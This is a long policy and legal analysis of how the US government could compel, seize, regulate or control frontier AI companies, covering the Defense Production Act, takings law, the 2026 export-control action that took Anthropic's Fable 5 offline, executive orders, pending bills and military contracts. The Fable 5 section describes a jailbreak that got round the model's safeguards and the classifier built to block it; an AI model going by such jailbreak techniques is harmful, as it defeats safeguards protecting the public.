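Agencies regularly use priority orders in defence procurement, including for software, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A priority order to an AI company moves the government to the front of the queue for a product that other customers can also buy. This is useful when computing power is short, but it gives officials little say over the product.

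Allocation is a much broader power. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president allocate services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent as he shall deem necessary". During the Korean War, officials used this power to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Presidents have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, whose work Rozenshtein draws on. Hastings-Woodhouse's idea of claiming most of the country's computing power for a government project would probably depend on this power.

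According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can ration a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips could plausibly meet that test. A model is a harder case because its owner can copy it at almost no cost, and only the computing power to run it is scarce.

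Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) works by funding production. In October 2026 President Trump said his administration would use the Act to spend $150 million on petrol and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for DPA work in fiscal 2027, mostly for minerals, chemicals and munitions. Even that is small next to Anthropic's compute commitments of more than $500 billion. Some purchases above $50 million also need an act of Congress. The Pentagon has also bought shares in some of its suppliers, but *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for these purchases and that the likely ones fail.

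The Biden administration used Title VII of the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training. The same title lets companies make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, with some protection from antitrust lawsuits. A president could in principle use it to help willing labs coordinate on security, or even on slowing AI development.

Most of these powers are temporary. They were due to expire on 30 September 2026, until Congress included an extension in a stopgap funding bill. An August draft of that bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in September. Congress had not passed another by the end of November, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell,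 2026). The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that if the Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, although they can arguably keep placing rated orders under some existing ones. The Act lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress revived it.

A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and narrow Title I so that the president could use priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. The limit may restrain presidents less than it seems, because they can declare national emergencies themselves.

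### Could the Act force a company to supply or change a model?

No court has decided whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to compel an AI company to provide a model. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, but then apparently dropped the threat and designated the company a supply-chain risk instead, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. The answer depends on whether the government wants a model the company already sells, the same model without the company's usage rules, or a retrained model.

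The government has the strongest case when it orders a product already on sale. Title I lets the president require any company to accept a defence contract it is capable of fulfilling. But a Commerce Department regulation lets companies refuse orders for things they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. A lab might use that rule to refuse an order for a model it keeps for internal use, or for a copy of a model's weights if it sells only access to the model.

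Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, think the Act can force companies to make products they do not ordinarily make. Baker replies that Congress would have had to say so clearly, and did not. The major questions doctrine strengthens his argument, because it requires clear words from Congress before courts let the executive claim a vast new power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

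Forcing a company to drop its rules on use is a closer question. The government can argue that it is asking for an existing product on different terms, because Claude, Anthropic's model, has the same weights and abilities whatever the contract forbids. Anthropic can argue that the rules are part of the service and that it offers nobody a version without them. The regulation also allows a company to refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, but here too the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, can direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side is sure to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

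A government might win a dispute over contract terms and still be unable to use a model as it wants. In jhallard's hypothetical about coercion, officials obtain Claude without the contested terms, but the model still refuses some military and surveillance tasks, so they have to demand a retrained model.

Retraining is the hardest demand to defend, because a model with different behaviour looks much more like a new product. The government could still point to the text of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which includes developing critical technology in its definition of services. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused the request, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI had relied on a much vaguer law, so the government would have a stronger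 case under the DPA.

A retraining order would also raise a free speech question. If a developer's choices about how to train a model are editorial choices, an order to remove the model's objections to autonomous weapons might compel the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle goes.

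Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* that some experts considered the threatened use of the Act unprecedented. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, called the threat to compel a redesign of a product's safety features probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in US history. That may be an overstatement, since the government issued no order, but a threat can have much of the effect of an order. The Act carries criminal penalties, so a company that received an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency injunction, and many companies would rather negotiate than do this.

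### Youngstown and the limits on a president

The leading case on whether a president can seize an industry without authorization from Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman feared that a strike would cut off the supply of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize the mills.

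Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that Truman's seizure order amounted to making law, which is Congress's job. Truman had not used the laws that allowed some seizures. His lawyers described the DPA's requisition procedure, which was then still in force, as too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes, and had decided against it.

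Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied approval. Presidential power is then at its greatest, and a court will rarely overrule it.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
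3. The president acts against Congress's express or implied will. Presidential power is then at its lowest, and a court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. If a president now ordered the commerce secretary to take possession of Anthropic, left its executives in place as managers, and cited only the powers of commander in chief, the company would argue that this seizure also belongs in the third category. Congress once gave presidents a power to requisition property but let it expire. In 2008 it passed a law allowing the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but it has passed nothing similar for AI developers. The government would argue for the second category because Congress has never considered seizing an AI company. The company's argument looks stronger, because the Court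 in 1952 treated the same kind of legislative history as evidence against Truman. A real emergency, such as a model spreading out of its developer's control, could still make judges reluctant to intervene.

A victory in court might also come too late. The steel case took about eight weeks from Truman's order to the final ruling, and the owners then got their mills back. A court could return an AI company's offices and computers, but by then the government could have copied the weights.

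### Two seizure laws that remain

A president would have a much stronger legal case for seizing a company if a statute authorized it, and two old statutes still allow seizures. Both apply to factories whose owners refuse to fill military orders.

The first, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, applies in peacetime. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If the company refuses, the president can immediately take possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and have a government agency run it. The government must pay a fair rent, and anyone who wilfully refuses to fill the order can go to prison for up to three years. For orders above $25 million, the president must notify Congress and then wait until it has been in session for 60 days.

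The second, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, applies only in war or when war is imminent. It lets the president order products a company could make as well as those it already makes, a broader power than the DPA grants in Baker's reading. It also lets the government seize plants that could readily start producing necessary military supplies.

Neither law fits an AI company well. A general-purpose model is not made exclusively for the armed forces, although a version built for the Pentagon might be. Access to a model is a service, but the peacetime law covers "articles or materials" and the wartime law covers "products or materials". The government could argue that a file of weights is a product, but it would then have to find a plant to seize. The data centres that run Claude mostly belong to other companies, which would not have refused any order. If a court accepted that one of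 these laws applied, the seizure would move into Jackson's first category.

### Emergency and secrecy powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is another possible route, though it gives a president no clear way to make an American company work for the Pentagon. Once a president has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes mainly from abroad, the Act lets the government block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. A president might use it to cut off an AI company's foreign customers or investors. Freezing property does not transfer ownership, however, and the Act allows the president to confiscate only certain foreign-owned property, and only when the country is at war or under attack. The Act also exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok defeat a ban in court in 2020, and an AI company could try the same argument.

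The government can use secrecy law to control a company's work without owning the company. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even if its creator works for a private company and has never seen a government document. If a model could produce a workable bomb design, officials might claim that its weights contained such information and restrict who could hold them. Nobody has tested that theory, and it would not cover a model whose dangerous abilities were in hacking or biology. A general secrecy regime for AI would need a new law. One possible template is the original Act of 1946, which put all fissionable material under government ownership. Congress allowed private nuclear power eight years later.

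The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. Each secrecy order lasts a year and can be renewed, and the inventor can claim compensation for damage the order causes. Several thousand orders are in force. But the process starts when someone applies for a patent, and AI labs usually protect their most valuable methods by keeping them secret.

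### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The clause does not authorize the president to take property, so a seizure would need a separate legal basis. If Congress authorized one, the public-use requirement would probably not be much of an obstacle, because the Supreme Court accepted even private economic development as a public use in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). The clause applies to almost any kind of property. Porcaro mentions patents, copyrights and company stock, and the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the clause can also protect trade secrets, which probably include model weights.

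Compensation normally means market value. At its target valuation, Anthropic's stock would cost $1.4 trillion, or about 19 months of national defence spending at the roughly $901 billion Congress authorized for fiscal 2026. The September stopgap held most programmes at that year's level. In February, when Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic as a $380 billion company, the stock would have cost about five months of defence spending at the same rate.

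The price could be higher. Porcaro expects shareholders to argue that a buyer would have to pay a premium for the whole company. A 30% premium would raise the price to $1.82 trillion, about two years of defence spending.

Porcaro mainly argues that the government might get control of Anthropic at a steep discount by claiming that the company's two control shares are worth very little. The holders of those shares would reply that control of a trillion-dollar company is obviously valuable. No close precedent indicates how a court would rule.

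A threat of seizure could lower the price too. In jhallard's scenario, investors start to doubt that the company will keep its intellectual property, so its valuation falls and it struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Courts try to ignore changes in value that the taking itself caused, but it would be hard to tell how much of a fall in an AI company's stock came from the government's threats and how much from a competitor's new model.

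The cost of compensating shareholders may not stop a president from seizing a company before Congress provides the money. Congress controls spending, but a standing appropriation called the Judgment Fund automatically pays most court awards against the United States. If Congress had authorized the seizure but set aside too little money, shareholders could sue for the rest, and the Treasury would pay them from the fund. If Congress had not authorized the seizure, a court would be more likely to order the company's return.

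### When regulation becomes a taking

The government can also reduce a company's value without taking anything from it. Courts usually decide whether it owes compensation by using the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of the station, and the city refused because the building was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking. It considered three factors:

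- the economic impact on the owner
- how far the rule interfered with the owner's reasonable, investment-backed expectations
- the character of the government's action, since a physical invasion looks more like a taking than a general programme that adjusts the benefits and burdens of economic life

The railway company lost largely because it could still use the station as it always had and earn a reasonable return.

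A three-month delay to one model would probably not be a taking. The company could keep selling its other models, and investors in frontier AI already know that regulation may come. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* (2026), an unsigned online analysis, suggests that licensing, limits on computing power or forced sharing of models could lead to claims if they destroyed a developer's business. A claim over forced sharing seems the most likely to succeed, because an order to hand over the weights resembles physical seizure, for which the government usually owes compensation regardless of the *Penn Central* factors.

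Congress could reduce the risk of takings claims by telling developers, before they apply for a licence, what they will have to share. In *Monsanto*, a pesticide maker had given trade secrets to regulators. The Court found that disclosing them could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality when it received them, but not if the company had submitted them knowing that the government might disclose them.

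### Bills that mention nationalization

Members of Congress have begun to mention nationalization in bills, but only as something to study. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn contains the same phrase about nationalization, which The Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning and not an immediate policy.

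Neither text would let a president seize a company. If anything, both would help a company in court, because asking officials to propose nationalization as an option suggests that Congress does not think the president already has that power.

### What the law cannot compel

Even after a lawful and fully compensated takeover, the government could not force the researchers to stay. The DPA's power to prioritize government orders explicitly excludes "contracts of employment", and the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. Courts generally will not order people to do work they personally contracted to do, although they may make them pay damages for breaking the contract.

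Congress could try conscription. During the Second World War, the army drafted young engineers and technicians and sent some to work at Los Alamos. But drafting people to keep them in a particular civilian job is politically much harder. In May 1946 President Truman asked Congress for power to draft striking railway workers. The House agreed within hours, but the Senate refused after the strike had ended.

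The government could more easily offer researchers money to stay, or make it harder for them to work abroad, but neither would guarantee good work. jhallard imagines a scenario in which every employee acts legally. The lab obeys an order to retrain its model but takes twice as long as usual, because employees stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves. Three or four important people then leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. The company has to reorganize its research teams, which slows projects unrelated to the government.

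## Security rules and government control over model releases

The US government has gained more control over frontier AI through security rules than through any power to seize a company. Most of this control is release control, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a company makes a model available. In June 2026, ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any intention to license AI models, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to withdraw its two newest models from every customer in less than five hours.

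### How control grows

The Cairo Review predicts that American government control will grow in three stages. Officials will first find out what AI companies are doing (visibility), then decide what those companies may do (conditional permission), and finally direct some of the work (operational integration).

A government can begin to monitor AI development by having companies report their large training runs, computing clusters and safety incidents. Testing before release can reveal more, because government staff use the model themselves and may find abilities that its developer missed. A company must file any report the law requires, but it can still release the model on schedule, even if the testers object. It can also refuse voluntary tests, although it may look suspicious if its competitors have all agreed to them.

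Under conditional permission, a company needs official approval for certain releases. Officials may also decide which customers count as trusted, make the company check its users' identities, or forbid it to publish a model's weights. The company can no longer release a model against the government's wishes. It can still keep the model in-house rather than change it, and it chooses what to train and whom to hire. But a model that stays in-house earns nothing from customers, so few companies could refuse changes for long.

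Operational integration covers classified development, secure facilities, vetted staff, and government priority over chips and electricity. Officials who grant security clearances decide who can work on a model, and could remove a researcher or even a chief executive by withdrawing a clearance. If the government guards the building, it has partial custody of the weights. A company can refuse these arrangements at the start, but once its best model and researchers are inside the secure site, it can refuse very little without stopping work altogether.

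A government can impose stricter controls without going through the earlier stages first. For example, the June letter restricted which of Anthropic's own employees could use its newest models while all federal testing of AI models was still voluntary.

### Reporting rules and voluntary tests

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to describe their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

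The order gave officials no power to block a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalized its rule.

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept the agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI later joined the testing programme. According to The Cairo Review, the department published a page announcing the new members and soon took it down, which suggests that officials disagreed about how closely to associate themselves with testing.

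### The June 2026 executive order

The White House invited AI executives to an executive order signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create two things.

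A classified process measures how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a separate voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

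The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public launch, so officials could have a model long before the public does. Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer could offer less. The order requires protection for the company's trade secrets, but it lets officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is over the threshold without learning where the threshold is. Outsiders could not check where the threshold is or whether a model is over it. The process covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

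A developer can refuse at every point. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, so an agency could still require a licence if another law allowed it to.

The Cairo Review describes the result as state access without formal state control and doubts that it will stay voluntary. Several AI executives reportedly already believed the government expected to get early access to their models and to be consulted regularly before major launches.

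### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations that used it to defend software. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

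Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor, partly because of the dispute over military use. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organizations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and the administration had approved it, but Anthropic later said that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

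Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He told Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

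Some accounts, including The Cairo Review's, attribute the warning to Amazon Web Services, the cloud business that hosts Anthropic's models. Amazon said only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks. The company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. Amazon supplied the evidence and the NSA reportedly wanted the controls, but it is not publicly known who proposed applying them to Fable 5 that Friday.

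The administration and Anthropic describe that day differently. According to The Next Web (2026), David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". An official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Anthropic's side described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified national security threat. These accounts are compatible if Anthropic heard a general demand and thought the evidence too weak to act on.

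The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The rule also applied to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

### The legal basis

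Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which export regulations allow the Bureau of Industry and Security to use to tell an individual company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public proposal and comment period that new regulations usually need, according to Lawfare. The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, another national security law website.

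A chip shipped to China leaves the United States, but when someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether this counts as an export and finds the government's case weak.

For foreigners in the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. But users of Fable 5 never see its weights, design or source code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations do not cover. The department could reply that foreign labs can train their own models on Fable 5's answers. The essay compares this to reverse-engineering a program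 from its compiled version, which is possible but slow. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled version as a deemed export.

The regulation the letter cited was also a strange choice, because it deals with military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter covered every foreign national. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. That law seems a better fit, but it still applies only when there is an export.

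According to Lawfare's analysis, the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, unlike the supply-chain risk designation. But the lawyer Charlie Bullock told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The government's argument looks strongest for employees who handle the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, who made up nearly all of the people affected.

A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and a week later the government lifted the controls. Such orders are harder to challenge than most agency decisions because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions normally used to ask a court to review an agency's reasoning. Challengers can still bring constitutional claims, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

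### Anthropic's answer and the end of the controls

Anthropic complied but disagreed publicly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic believed no company could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard would stop nearly every frontier release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

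The technical evidence mostly supports the company. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. The models included Kimi K2.7, which is Chinese, so if the company is right, foreigners could already get from China the ability that the controls denied them.

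Officials still had reason to worry, because Anthropic itself had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release, and a narrow jailbreak might have been the first of many. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and paused access.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with officials to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

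Anthropic also committed to giving officials expanded access before it released any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security. It promised to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. The June order had made early access optional, but Anthropic committed to it while two of its main products were off the market.

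Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The order of 2 June had disclaimed any such approval. An official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration, and a person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that resisted one.

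### A voluntary accord with deadlines

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented it as a way of working with the industry instead of regulating it.

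A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. It started work in October by telling the labs to report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December the task force and the companies agreed that by the end of the month each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. They also set deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

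According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), a company that misses a date faces no penalty. On paper, then, the accord is a mild form of visibility. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and the companies know that the Commerce Department can send another letter, so it is hard to say how voluntary their cooperation is.

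### The bills before Congress

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for a federal law in June, but they disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a release. Khan (2026) compares the proposals in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI wanted CAISI to test every frontier model before release, but without the power to block one, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a system closer to aviation safety regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

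An earlier proposal in Congress, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, would have made testing compulsory for any developer above a set level of computing power. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, which included audits, incident reports and risk assessments that varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

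*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals under consideration by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the bill that Anthropic circulated privately until Politico published it in October.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government could block one | State laws |
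|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised by Trahan) | Independent organizations | If it is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones stay |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Until it has approval, which every advanced model needs before release | Stronger ones stay |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | If the commerce secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones stay |
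| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who need no licence | After it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Some lose their force |

The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest in a model's life. Its evaluators would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt work almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

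Government testers would have a practical advantage over the independent organizations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts. Khan points out that no industry of qualified AI assessors exists yet, and that the government could probably test labs faster and more independently because there are only about five at the frontier. There are also no agreed methods for measuring some of the worst risks, such as loss of control. Khan therefore warns against cancelling state laws before a federal system works, because this would leave a period with no working rules.

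Anthropic's draft was much weaker than its proposal in June. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Officials would have had to convince a court, which would have protected Anthropic from another letter like Lutnick's and also helped companies with less political influence. But officials would have struggled to show that a catastrophe was imminent before anyone had used the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws, which it said was "not precise enough".

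None of these proposals had become law by 4 December. Of the three December proposals, only the SAFE AI Act had open supporters from both parties, and Celeste Maloy was the only Republican among them. Democrats won the midterm elections and will take control of Congress in January 2027. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump could veto any bill that passes.

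### Is strong regulation nationalization?

The European Union already has a law of this kind, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Commission can demand access to a model and its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. Developers do not need permission to release a model.

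The Commission can therefore do to a model what Lutnick did to Fable 5, but it must follow a procedure. The law defines which models it covers and what their makers must do. A company can respond to the Commission's findings and ask the EU's Court of Justice to review a fine. The Commission has no right to take custody of a model or order a use that its maker forbids. A company that finds the rules intolerable can also stop selling in Europe, whereas an American company cannot easily leave the United States.

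This is therefore regulation, though strict. The MONITOR Act would probably be regulation too, if its approvals depended on criteria that a company could read and meet. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. That would still be a real change, because in June Anthropic got a phone call and a letter with no details, while agencies that write binding rules normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons.

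Under the informal arrangement, officials chose one company, applied an unpublished standard, and decided for themselves when it had done enough. This makes the arrangement closer to soft nationalization than the licensing bill is, although supporters of the arrangement call it voluntary and would call the bill heavy-handed.

The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify. Its safety standards and liability rules are ordinary regulation, and its evaluators resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. But an official who can set the speed of a company's research, or halt its work because a model seems unacceptably dangerous, makes decisions that usually belong to management. The companies would be in roughly the position of a nuclear utility if CAISI set the same limits for every lab and had to justify them, but CAISI would be running part of their research if it negotiated separate limits with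 each lab in private.

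## Military contracts and classified use

A government can also gain control over an AI company by becoming its customer. This usually happens through procurement dependence, in which a company relies so heavily on government contracts that the government can influence its conduct. Frontier AI companies earn too little from the military for this to work well. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, even at the risk of losing a $200 million contract. The Pentagon then tried to cut the company off from other customers as well.

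### How a buyer gains control

A company that hires staff and rents computers to serve one large customer cannot easily afford to lose that customer. Lockheed Martin, for example, made 73% of its 2024 sales to the US government.

Classified work ties a supplier more closely to the government. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the government withdraws a clearance, the company loses all its classified work at once. A clearance also protects its holder somewhat from new competitors, which face the same wait.

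Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the terms for this work were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

When a model runs on classified government networks, neither its maker nor the public can see how it is used. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter a model that is already running there, or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The Pentagon or its contractor therefore holds a working copy and controls who uses it. Only a contract binds the customer to Anthropic's usage policy, and the company has no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic still decides how to train the next version.

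A buyer as large as the Pentagon can also hurt a supplier by excluding it. Thousands of companies work for the military, and many also buy AI for other purposes. A contractor that has to keep Claude out of its military work may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere. Lawyers at Blank Rome have suggested that contractors consider this, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

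### Which side needs the other more

The Pentagon's July 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the roughly $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. The government's total share of Anthropic's revenue was higher, because this figure excludes sales to civilian agencies and through contractors.

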